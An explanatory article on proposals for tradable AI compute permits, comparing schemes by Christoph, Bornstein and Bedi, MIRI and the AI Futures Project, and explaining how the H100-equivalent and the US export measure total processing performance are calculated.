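# Tradable compute permits and the H100-equivalent: how AI computing power would be capped, metered and traded

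## Computing power and permit markets: the background

A tradable compute permit would entitle its holder to own or use a set amount of AI computing power. A government, or several acting together, would issue a limited number of permits, which firms could buy and sell. The idea is based on the markets in which power stations and steelworks trade the right to emit carbon dioxide. So far it has only been proposed, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what to count and in what unit.

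### What an AI chip does

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Running the network means multiplying an input by those weights, adding up the products and passing the results to the next layer, which repeats the process. Each step is simple, but there are a great many of them, and most can run at the same time. Developers therefore use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for drawing images, which have thousands of small arithmetic units working at once. The GPU mentioned most often in policy debates is the H100, from the American company Nvidia.

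One such addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP is an amount and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the amount to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, used both measures. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the order's reporting rules. Developers had to notify the government of any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and of any cluster of networked chips capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that limit would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, at full speed to reach the training threshold. It would hold roughly 100,000 H100s, at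 the usual rating of 989 trillion FLOP/s apiece. In practice the run would take longer, because real workloads use only part of a chip's arithmetic capacity, a share known as utilisation.

Chips do this arithmetic for two purposes, training and inference. Training builds or changes a model by adjusting its weights as it works through enormous quantities of text or images. Inference runs the finished model to produce an output, such as an answer to a question. A training run takes far more compute than an answer, but a popular model gives billions of answers. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that an average exchange with a model of half a trillion weights takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. That is roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each of 750 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). They assume that OpenAI receives 2.5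 billion prompts a day, which brings the total to about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, not far below the 10²⁷ FLOP that they say the largest training runs are approaching. The model size is an assumption, so the total is reliable only as an order of magnitude. It is still consistent with older industry figures that Sastry and colleagues collect, including an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its workload. A permit for training alone would therefore leave a large part of the world's AI computing outside the cap.

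### Why regulators look at compute

Compute interests regulators partly because AI models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more of it in training. Sastry and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Large installations are also hard to hide, since the same paper estimates that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas a published algorithm or a leaked model can be copied at almost no cost. Chip production also depends on very few firms. When the paper was published, Nvidia had over 90% of the market in data-centre GPU design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, built the lithography machines that TSMC needed. The market shares will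 have changed since.

The remaining attraction is that compute is quantifiable, and a permit market depends on this more than on anything else. Sastry and colleagues list operations per second, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the bandwidth between chips as specifications that anyone can measure. Each is easy to read off a data sheet. But a permit needs a single number, so the market also needs a way to reduce these four measurements to one.

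A cap on compute would have limits even if compute could be measured perfectly. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point to AlphaFold 2, which reached superhuman performance at predicting protein structures with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. (They also note that several people who wrote the underlying paper work at OpenAI, and say that suspicion on that account is healthy.) *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate held, a cap left unchanged for three years would by the end allow work that had once needed sixteen times as much compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) checks how many past innovations would have been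 possible under caps of various sizes, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

### How cap-and-trade works

Suppose two firms, Ash and Birch, run identical chips and each use 100 million chip-hours a year (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). The regulator first caps their combined use at 140 million chip-hours, so they must cut 60 million between them. It then issues 140 million permits for the year.

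The regulator must then allocate the permits. It can auction them, which raises money, or give them away, which firms prefer. Bornstein and Bedi note that carbon markets in the EU, China, California and South Korea give away some or all of their allowances, for fear that factories will otherwise move to places with laxer rules. One way to give permits away is grandfathering, in which a firm's allocation A is its historical use H times a scaling factor γ below one: A = γ × H. With γ at 0.7, Ash and Birch get 70 million permits each. Another is benchmarking, in which the regulator multiplies a firm's output, say tonnes of steel, by a standard quantity of emissions per tonne, which it may take from the cleanest tenth of producers. Benchmarking rewards efficiency, but it would work badly for AI because there is no agreed measure of an AI company's output. The awards also grow with output, so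 the regulator would have to scale them all back to keep the total under a fixed cap.

The firms then trade permits at an agreed price of 2 dollars each. Ash's software is wasteful, so its engineers can save chip-hours at a cost of 1 dollar each. Birch has already cut its waste, so each further chip-hour it gives up costs it 4 dollars in lost business.

| | No trade | Trade at 2 dollars per permit |
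|---|---|---|
| Ash's cut (million chip-hours) | 30 | 60 |
| Birch's cut (million chip-hours) | 30 | 0 |
| Ash's cost after permit sales (million dollars) | 30 | 0 |
| Birch's cost including permit purchases (million dollars) | 120 | 60 |
| Total cost (million dollars) | 150 | 60 |

Ash does all the cutting, at a cost of 60 million dollars, and recovers that sum by selling Birch 30 million permits. Both firms are better off than without trade, and the cut is still 60 million chip-hours. Any price between 1 and 4 dollars would produce the same total cut but divide the gain differently. A regulator who knew both firms' costs could have ordered this split, but regulators rarely know them, and each firm has a motive to claim that its own chip-hours are the more valuable.

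In practice, each additional cut costs a firm more than the last, so Ash would not normally make all the cuts. The firms would trade until the last chip-hour each gave up cost the same amount, which would be the permit price p. If C′ is a firm's cost of cutting one more chip-hour, the combined cost is lowest when C′(Ash) = C′(Birch) = p. If the two costs differ, say 2 dollars at Ash and 3 at Birch, moving one chip-hour of cuts from Birch to Ash saves a dollar without changing the total amount cut.

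The regulator monitors how many chip-hours the firms use. At the end of the year they surrender permits to cover that use, 40 million from Ash and 100 million from Birch, and a firm that comes up short pays a penalty. The penalty has to exceed the price of a permit, or firms will pay it instead of buying permits. The cap also has to be lower than what firms would otherwise use. Had the regulator issued 220 million permits for 200 million chip-hours of use, nobody would have needed to buy one. The EU's carbon market had a similar problem after its launch in 2005. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, reports that over-allocation crashed the price, that regulators then tightened the cap, and that covered emissions have since fallen by about 47%. Subsidies for renewable power and a recession also contributed to that fall.

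The saving in the table assumes that the chip-hour Ash gives up and the chip-hour Birch takes on represent the same amount of computing, which is true when their chips are identical. Suppose instead that Birch's chips do twice as much computing per permit because the regulator's unit underrates them. Without trade, the two firms do 70 + 2 × 70 = 210 million hours' worth of computing, measured in hours on Ash's chips. With trade, they do 40 + 2 × 100 = 240 million. Trade has increased the total computing without changing the number of permits, and a buyer who understands the unit will deliberately look for underrated chips.

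Carbon markets have less of this problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm". An hour of weather forecasting may use the same amount of computing power as an hour of designing pathogens, so he proposes that regulators adjust the number of permits a developer needs according to the risk.

### What a permit could cover

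A permit could apply to the chips a firm holds (a stock), its use of them over a period (a flow), or the FLOP that go into one training run (a run total). If a developer trains a model by running 10,000 H100s at full speed for 100 days, the stock is 10,000 chips, the flow is 24 million chip-hours, and the run total is about 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using 20,000 chips for 50 days would double the stock but leave the flow and run total unchanged. If the developer split the work into two separate 50-day runs on the original 10,000 chips, the stock and flow would stay the same, but each run would have half the original run total.

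Stock permits are the simplest to check, because an inspector can count chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a hardware cap of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, enough for 5 H100s or 16 of the older A100s. But the holder needs the same permits whether the chips are busy or idle, so a stock cap doesn't reward computing less and somewhat encourages running every chip around the clock. The permits to build compute in *AI 2040*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, are stock permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that a charge for such permits is harder to dodge than a later tax on the same machines, because the state collects the money before the hardware exists.

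Under a flow permit, an idle chip uses up no permits and better software pays for itself, as it did for Ash. This requires a meter that the regulator can trust. Christoph is optimistic about that because cloud companies already bill their customers by the GPU-hour. But while the seller and the customer both want a bill to be accurate, both have a reason to understate usage in a permit record.

Most drafters of rules have so far chosen to limit the total compute of a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set numerical thresholds, and all four would prohibit training above some total, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP; two also cap speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. To enforce a run total, a regulator has to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are, and has to decide what counts as part of the run.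 *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* finds no agreed standard for this. Most estimates count only the final round of pre-training (the long first phase, on general data), while the EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A cap on each run also doesn't limit the number of runs, so by itself it gives firms nothing to trade. Christoph avoids this problem by capping the combined compute of all high-stakes runs in a given period, which in effect turns the run total back into a flow, limited to the runs classed as high-stakes.

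Firms own many kinds of chips, so the regulator needs a common unit to add them up. The usual candidate is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which measures a chip's peak arithmetic speed as a multiple of an H100's. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets the H100's speed at 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100e, and one H100e held or used for an hour is one H100e-hour.

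Even the reference chip needs a stated convention for measuring its speed. Bornstein and Bedi give the H100's maximum 16-bit speed as 133.8 trillion FLOP/s, less than a seventh of the treaty draft's figure, presumably because the two figures refer to different arithmetic circuits on the chip.

### The legal position in December 2026

No jurisdiction appears to have enacted a tradable compute permit as of 1 December 2026. The closest rule in force is an American export control from November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for chips bound for a data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of aggregate "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. ChinaTalk's *Remote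 Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the threshold at roughly 760 H100s. The rule adds together the performance of different kinds of chips, as a permit market would have to, but it sets no overall cap and creates no allowances that firms could trade.

Private trading in compute is also under way or about to begin. In May 2026 the exchange operator CME Group and the data firm Silicon Data announced futures contracts on GPU rental prices, subject to regulatory approval. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes the contracts' underlying unit as one H100 running 16-bit arithmetic for one hour, which is similar to the H100e-hour. Buyers of these futures take a position on the price of renting chips. Unlike tradable permits, the futures are not required for computing, and no authority limits their number.

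The evidence that no government has enacted a compute permit market is strongest for the United States. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) discusses federal measures on chip exports, incident reporting and the pre-emption of state law, but no permit market. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 109 AI laws and 28 data-centre laws passed by the states by 1 July, and sees the states' attention shifting towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection. The evidence for the rest of the world is thinner and comes largely from advocates, who write as though no such market exists. Christoph asks readers to "imagine" the scheme, Bornstein and Bedi complain that AI governance lacks market-based methods, and the AI Futures Project offers its plan as a recommendation.

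## What the permit proposals would cap

Two proposals from early 2026 would have AI firms trade permits for computing. Christoph, writing for the World Economic Forum, would cap only the training of high-stakes models, while Bornstein and Bedi would cap only inference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless governments halt it, has drafted a treaty that limits both training and hardware but allows no trade. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes a permit market as a secondary part of a deal between the United States and China.

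| | Christoph | Bornstein and Bedi | MIRI draft agreement | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | Developers of high-stakes models | Companies above a set number of FLOP | Anyone training above 10²² FLOP | Builders of compute and robots |
| Activity | Training | Inference for customers | Training, and holding chips | Adding to the stock |
| Unit | "Compute units", times a risk multiplier | Power, such as one megawatt | FLOP per run, H100s per site | H100-equivalent GPUs, and robots |
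| Allocation | Auction | Free, by formula | Case-by-case approval, no trade | National caps, with permit revenue going to citizens |
| Who checks | Independent evaluators and random audits | An unnamed "governing body" | Coalition authorities, with separate American and Chinese checks | Each country regulates its own firms, and the others verify |

The H100-equivalent is necessary only where a cap counts hardware of different makes, as in the last two columns. Christoph's compute units could be either H100e-hours or FLOP, and he doesn't choose between them.

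### Training permits weighted by risk

Under Christoph's proposal, a regulator would first decide which training runs are high-stakes, based on the compute they use and other signs of how capable the model will be. It would then cap the total compute available to those runs over a period and auction the permits. A run that uses Q units of compute would need m × Q permits, where m is a risk multiplier that goes down if independent evaluators find strong safeguards and up if they don't.

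Christoph gives no values for m, so these are illustrative. A run of 10 million H100e-hours is about six weeks of work for 10,000 H100s. A developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would surrender 8 million permits for it, while one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would surrender 15 million. At 2 dollars a permit, they would pay 16 million and 30 million dollars. The second developer could therefore spend up to 14 million dollars on safeguards that lower its multiplier to 0.8 and recover the money on the first run. It would save the same amount again on the next run of that size.

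The multiplier also means the cap no longer fixes the amount of computing. If the regulator issues 120 million permits, developers can use 150 million H100e-hours at a multiplier of 0.8 but only 80 million at 1.5. So if evaluators became more lenient, or developers got better at passing the tests, the compute going into high-stakes runs could nearly double without any extra permits. Another difficulty is that a developer has to budget for permits before the run, when there is no model to test. Evaluators would have to go by the developer's security, release plans and earlier models, and perhaps correct the multiplier afterwards.

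Christoph cites banking as a precedent, since regulators make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. He grants that bank regulators also struggle with measurement and gaming, and he expects developers to split their runs to stay under the threshold. If high-stakes training began at 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could train a model for 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, have a subsidiary train it for another 9 × 10²⁵, and surrender no permits unless the regulator added the two stages together.

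He relies on random audits and escalating penalties for enforcement, so that hiding a run costs more on average than paying for it. If auditors caught one hidden run in ten, the penalty for hiding the $30 million run would have to exceed $300 million.

### Allowances for inference

Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce AI's electricity use and help universities and small companies compete better with large companies. They exempt training because they think capping it would be harsh and would damage research. They point out that companies like OpenAI earn most of their revenue from inference.

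Each year a governing body would give free allowances to every company that uses more than a set number of FLOP. A company's allocation is

A = O × B × C

Here O is the company's output, which Bornstein and Bedi measure as the number of FLOP it uses, perhaps as a rolling average over two years. B is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP. C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator can raise for a company that runs on clean electricity or lower for one that has broken the rules or acted as a monopolist. The result, A, is in units of power. A one-megawatt allowance would run at most 800 H100s, since each draws at least 1.25 kilowatts on the estimate by Sastry and colleagues. If the company's own hardware needs E units of power per FLOP, its allowances cover F = A / E FLOP. (Strictly speaking, B and E should be amounts of energy, since a watt is already a rate, but this doesn't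 affect the argument.)

Suppose Ash and Birch, the two firms from the previous section, now have different hardware. Each did 100 units of computing last year, but Ash needs 1.2 units of power per unit and Birch only 0.6. If the benchmark is their average, 0.9, and C is 1, each firm gets 90 allowances. Ash needs 120 to carry on as before and Birch needs 60, so Birch sells Ash its spare 30. The less efficient firm has paid the more efficient one, as Bornstein and Bedi intend, but both do as much computing as before.

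A tighter benchmark doesn't necessarily change that. Bornstein and Bedi mention existing schemes that set the benchmark at 90% of the average, which here would leave 162 allowances between the two companies. But Birch gets twice as much computing from each allowance as Ash. If Birch bought all 162 and had enough chips to use them, it could do 270 units of computing, more than the 200 the two companies did together before the scheme began.

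The scheme therefore caps electricity, and computing can grow under the cap. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year as companies become more efficient, and the total number of FLOP to fall with it. Their formulas don't support the expected fall in FLOP. Substituting the allocation into the expression for F gives F = O × C × (B / E), so if the benchmark and a company's own power needs both fall by half, the company can do as many FLOP as before.

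Measuring output in FLOP also weakens the incentive to become more efficient. A company that rewrites its software to answer the same questions with half the FLOP will have allowances to sell this year, but it will receive fewer in later years because its O has also fallen. Bornstein and Bedi cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of efficiency, partly because its models use only some of their weights for each token. Under their formula, that efficiency would reduce DeepSeek's later allocations. The universities and small companies they want to help would often fall below the FLOP threshold and so get no allowances to sell.

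#### The result that firms compute less

Bornstein and Bedi also offer a proof that a company will use less compute under their scheme than without it. They suppose that a company wants to keep its model's error low without spending too much on computing. If x is the number of FLOP it uses, the error is 1/xᵏ, where k is a positive number that says how quickly the error falls as x grows. Each FLOP costs a. The company therefore chooses x to maximise

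u(x) = −1/xᵏ − ax

The best choice is where one more FLOP reduces the error by as much as it costs, so k/xᵏ⁺¹ = a and x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

Under cap-and-trade, the company can also sell y FLOP's worth of allowances at a price b each, or buy them, in which case y is negative. What it uses and what it sells together can't exceed its allocation F, so it now maximises −1/xᵏ − ax + by with x + y ≤ F. It has no reason to leave a saleable allowance unused, so y = F − x. Substituting that in gives

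−1/xᵏ − (a + b)x + bF

The last term doesn't depend on x, so the company's decision changes only because a FLOP now costs a + b. The added cost b applies because a company that uses an allowance can't sell it. The new best choice is x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)), which is smaller than the old one whenever b is above zero. With k at 1 and both a and b at 0.01, in arbitrary units, the company cuts its computing from 10 units to about 7.1.

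The algebra is right, but the allocation F doesn't appear in the formula for x*, so the company uses 7.1 units whether the regulator gives it allowances for 5 units or for 100. Any reduction in use comes from b, and Bornstein and Bedi simply assume a value for it. A tax of b on every FLOP would have the same effect.

In a real market the price would depend on the cap. Suppose many identical companies each have an allocation of F. The price b must settle where each company wants to use exactly F, which means b = k/Fᵏ⁺¹ − a. With the same k and a as before, an allocation of 8 units gives a price of about 0.0056. An allocation of 10 or more gives a price of zero, and companies compute as much as they would have without the scheme. So the proof holds only if the regulator has already set the cap below what companies would otherwise use.

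Bornstein and Bedi's simulations also show some companies better off under the scheme, which happens when a company's allocation is large enough. In the example with both prices at 0.01, a company with an allocation of 10 units would use 7.1, sell 2.9, and end up ahead. Its gain is a transfer from companies that are short of allowances and have to buy them. If every company were identical and had the same allocation, they would all want to sell at that price and none would want to buy.

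Other assumptions are also doubtful. The relationship between FLOP and error comes mostly from research on training larger models with more data, but the scheme also covers inference, where a company's computing depends largely on how many customers it has, and the model doesn't include customers. Each company takes the permit price as given, although Bornstein and Bedi themselves call the market for leading AI models an oligopoly, and a large buyer in an oligopoly can move the price. The model also treats E, the power a company needs per FLOP, as a constant, so companies can't choose to become more efficient, even though the scheme is meant to encourage efficiency.

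### Limits without a market

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI researchers propose to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Companies have already trained models above the proposed limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. Existing models could stay in use.

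The agreement's proponents admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and say this is a reason to set the limit low. The coalition could change the thresholds as algorithms improve, and the agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms.

The draft would also limit any site outside the monitoring system to 16 H100s. At full speed, these would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At a more realistic half speed, those times would double. A small hidden site could therefore do some training without the required approval, but it would need years to do training that the agreement prohibits outright.

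Such a limit works by keeping unmonitored chips apart, so a market would defeat its purpose. If each site could sell its entitlement to 16 unmonitored chips, and a hundred sites sold theirs to one buyer, the world would have the same number of unmonitored chips as before. But the buyer would have 1,600 of them in one place and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week.

The drawback of doing without a market is that officials have to decide which runs to allow. Nobody needs permission for a run below 10²² FLOP, but between the two thresholds the authorities would have to judge each application on its merits. If they had to ration approvals, they would have no price to use in judging which applicant valued a run most.

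### Caps on growth in *Plan A*

*Plan A* includes tradable permits, though Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its co-authors, says they are not one of the plan's core principles. He describes them in a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the scenario, AI systems reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and stay there for several years. Companies can still make more copies of them, and more robots, and the economy grows so fast that governments become alarmed. Governments then hold growth to about one doubling a year with what Kokotajlo calls "a sort of cap-and-trade regime on compute and robots", and they pay the revenue to citizens, most of whom no longer have jobs.

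*Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review of the scenario, quotes a long passage describing the caps. In it, the participating countries confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, where they monitor it much as they monitor data centres, and let the production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States is capped at 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalent GPUs. Permits are so scarce that one for a robot costs around 200,000 dollars. The passage doesn't give a price for compute.

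The compute cap is five billion H100-equivalents. That many actual H100s would draw at least 6,250 gigawatts, at the same 1.25 kilowatts per chip as before. Christoph cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. The scenario must therefore assume chips far more efficient than an H100, and by 2032 the cap would be measured in units of a chip that few people still used.

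The reviewer expects the robot caps to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Caps based on population would reduce China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to caps based on how many robots each country already had. Countries would also argue about what counts as a robot, just as they would argue about compute caps unless they had already agreed on what counts as an H100-equivalent.

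*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten defending *Plan A*, lists the plan's rules for chips, most of which are unrelated to trade. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell their chips. Eventually the chips would have software that let either the United States or China stop them from running. Data centres that trained AI would also have to publish basic facts about their training runs, such as their size, and be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed to run.

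Ordinary phones and laptops would be exempt for now. *Plan A* estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which would be very hard to do in secret. If production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double, the plan suggests extending cap-and-trade to them or redesigning them so that their chips would be useless for AI training. Critics have called the plan a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten replies that the American government already treats factories and pharmacies that handle controlled medicines in much the same way, and that there are fewer chip factories to inspect.

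*Plan A* slows AI mainly by restricting research, and it lets the stock of chips keep growing. In a blog post about further work on the scenario, co-author Larsen (2026) discusses the researcher Tom Davidson's criticism that, if the deal collapsed, companies could turn all the extra chips to AI research at once, making progress faster than if there had never been a deal. Larsen suggests working out a version that limits compute instead of algorithms, which he thinks would be easier to enforce. He also lists "GPU Arms Control", under which countries would agree to limit their stock of GPUs or the number they add. His team's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute would make AI's runaway self-improvement about six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. If that is right, a compute cap could slow AI considerably, though by a smaller factor than the cut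 in compute.

### The case for trade, and the objections

The main argument for letting firms trade, as the previous section explained, is that the regulator doesn't know whose computing is worth the most. Christoph expects a market to direct scarce compute to its most valuable uses without the regulator writing detailed rules that soon go out of date. Trade also lets newcomers buy permits. Under a fixed allocation based on past use, a company that started last year would get almost nothing and couldn't buy more.

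But a large company has reasons to outbid a newcomer for permits. Suppose a newcomer needs 3 million permits and expects to make 9 million dollars with them, so it can pay up to 3 dollars each. If its arrival would cost the market leader 15 million dollars in profit, the leader can pay up to 5 dollars for each of those permits and leave them unused. Europe's carbon market has thousands of participants, so no one of them gains much by keeping permits from another, but only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, and they compete directly with one another.

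Bornstein and Bedi would let the regulator reduce the assistance factor C for a company that acts as a monopolist. That would cut the company's free allocation, but a rich company could buy the missing permits from others. A limit on how many permits one company may hold would be more effective, provided that the regulator also counted permits held by the company's subsidiaries and partners.

Companies could also hoard permits for later use. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies bank unused allowances from one year to the next, as carbon markets do, though their model covers a single year and so leaves banking out. Banking does little harm in carbon markets because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that the year of its release hardly matters. It also rewards early cuts and keeps the price from collapsing at the end of each year. But in a market for training permits, a developer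 that normally used 40 million permits a year could save half of them for three years, then use 100 million on a single run in the fourth. The regulator could make permits expire or limit how many a company may carry over, but this would make the market more volatile.

A related worry is that the scheme would turn the industry into a cartel enforced by the government. A cartel raises prices by agreeing to produce less. If the government capped compute and gave the permits to existing companies, AI services would become scarcer and more expensive, and those companies would collect the extra profit. The obvious remedy is to auction the permits. Christoph would spend the proceeds on auditing and AI infrastructure in countries that lack them, and *Plan A* would pay citizens a dividend. But Bornstein and Bedi fear that companies made to pay for allowances would move abroad, a problem they call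 "AI leakage". This is a serious risk for a scheme in one country, but much less of one if the United States, China and most other countries with large data centres all charge for permits.

*Plan A* would also guard against a cartel by spreading chips and knowledge more widely. Companies would have to publish their research, and middle-sized countries would get a share of compute in return for joining. The plan predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Astral Codex Ten warns that a government might adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as its ban on training new open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and drop the parts that spread it.

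The objection that compute isn't harm is more fundamental than the others because it concerns what the permits measure. Christoph accepts the objection, but points to the risk multiplier and notes that permits would operate alongside evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular uses. He thinks an imperfect price on risky computing is still better than none. The multiplier might deal with a developer whose safeguards are weak, but it would do less about a danger that depends on how much compute goes into a single model. Ten developers that each train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP use as much compute as one developer that trains a model with 10²⁷, but the single model will probably be more capable than any of the ten, and trading makes it easier to assemble the permits for it.

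Whether a permit market makes sense depends heavily on what the cap is for. Electricity use and economic disruption grow with the total amount of computing, so it matters less who does it, and trading permits lowers the cost of any given cut. If the cap is meant to prevent one very capable model, which is what the MIRI researchers fear, it has to limit each training run, and companies can't be allowed to buy a higher limit. A regulator worried about both could let companies trade permits for total computing and also set a limit on each run that they couldn't pay to exceed.

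## How the H100-equivalent is calculated

Anyone who has a chip's data sheet and the H100's can convert a stock of that chip into H100-equivalents in four steps.

1. Choose a number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number it multiplies. Most AI chips run faster on shorter numbers, which are less precise.
2. Look up the chip's peak speed in that format on the maker's data sheet, leaving out any speed-up from "sparsity".
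3. Divide by the H100's peak speed in the same format.
4. Multiply by the number of chips.

For n chips with a peak speed of R each, this gives

H100e = n × R / R(H100)

*AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, uses Google's TPU v7 as its example. A TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

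A firm with several kinds of chip adds up their H100-equivalents (H100e). Suppose Birch owns 10,000 H100s, 20,000 of the older A100s and 5,000 TPU v7s. An A100 is 0.315 times as fast as an H100, and a TPU v7 is 2.3 times as fast, so Birch holds 10,000 + 6,300 + 11,500 = 27,800 H100e. Under a stock permit system, it would need 27,800 permits.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists an SXM version, which is built into dedicated AI servers, and a PCIe version, which fits a standard expansion slot. Without sparsity, the SXM version's 16-bit speed is about 989 trillion FLOP/s and the PCIe version's is about 756 trillion. The H100-equivalent normally refers to the SXM version, so a PCIe H100 counts as about 0.76 of an H100-equivalent.

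Even the SXM figure has changed slightly. An early data sheet from Nvidia (2024) rounds the 16-bit speed with sparsity to 2,000 trillion FLOP/s, while the other data sheet gives 1,979 trillion. The difference is only about 1%, but under a cap of 10 million H100e it would amount to about 100,000 permits. A permit law would therefore do better to state the reference speed as a number than to refer to "an H100".

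### Why advertised speeds are doubled

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists a speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice what the MIRI treaty draft uses for the chip. According to a footnote on the early data sheet, the starred speeds assume sparsity and are half as high without it.

A model is sparse if many of its weights are zero. Multiplying an input by zero adds nothing to the total, so a chip can save time by skipping that step. The H100 can double its speed this way only if the zeros follow a regular pattern, called structured sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip stores the other two weights with their positions and multiplies only those two weights.

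Suppose four weights are 3, 0, 0 and 5, and the matching inputs are 2, 7, 1 and 4. An ordinary chip computes 3 × 2 + 0 × 7 + 0 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 26. A chip that uses sparsity skips the zero weights and computes 3 × 2 + 5 × 4, which gives the same answer. Its advertised speed counts all four multiplications, although the chip did only two.

Trained models don't usually have their zeros in this pattern. To create it, a developer has to remove half of the weights in the affected layers, and often has to train the model further to recover the lost accuracy. Many users never do this, so they can't get the advertised speed.

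Counting sparsity would also distort comparisons between chipmakers. Huawei's Ascend 910B, a Chinese AI chip, does about 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 0.32 H100e when measured against the H100's speed without sparsity. If the regulator used the H100's advertised speed instead, the Ascend would count as 0.16 H100e, and a company could own twice as many for the same number of permits. American export rules and Epoch AI's databases use speeds without sparsity, known as dense speeds.

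The mistake is easy to make because 1,979 trillion operations per second is also the H100's dense 8-bit speed. Using it as the dense 16-bit speed overstates the H100's performance by a factor of two.

### The conventions in use

The treaty draft uses 16-bit arithmetic, so its reference speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI's chip sales database uses 8-bit arithmetic and a reference speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that companies now widely use 8-bit formats for inference and the major AI laboratories also train with them. It adds that the choice rarely matters, because a chip usually runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the ratio between two chips' speeds stays the same.

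The American government's measure, total processing performance (TPP), combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, adopted TPP in October 2023 to replace a similar measure based on trillions of operations per second. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reports a commenter's objection that the industry has no consistent definition of an "operation". BIS agreed that the old measure was ambiguous and defined TPP more exactly.

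The text of the rule, which the government publishes on GovInfo, defines TPP as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, D = A × B + C. The formula includes a factor of 2 because data sheets conventionally count each step as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer of A and B, so multiplying a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit input counts as 16-bit arithmetic. The length of C, the running total, doesn't matter.

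Many chips can work in several formats. The exporter calculates the TPP for each format, using dense speeds, and takes the highest. The main candidates for the H100 are as follows.

| Format | Advertised speed (trillion per second) | Dense speed | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
| BF16 | 1,979 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
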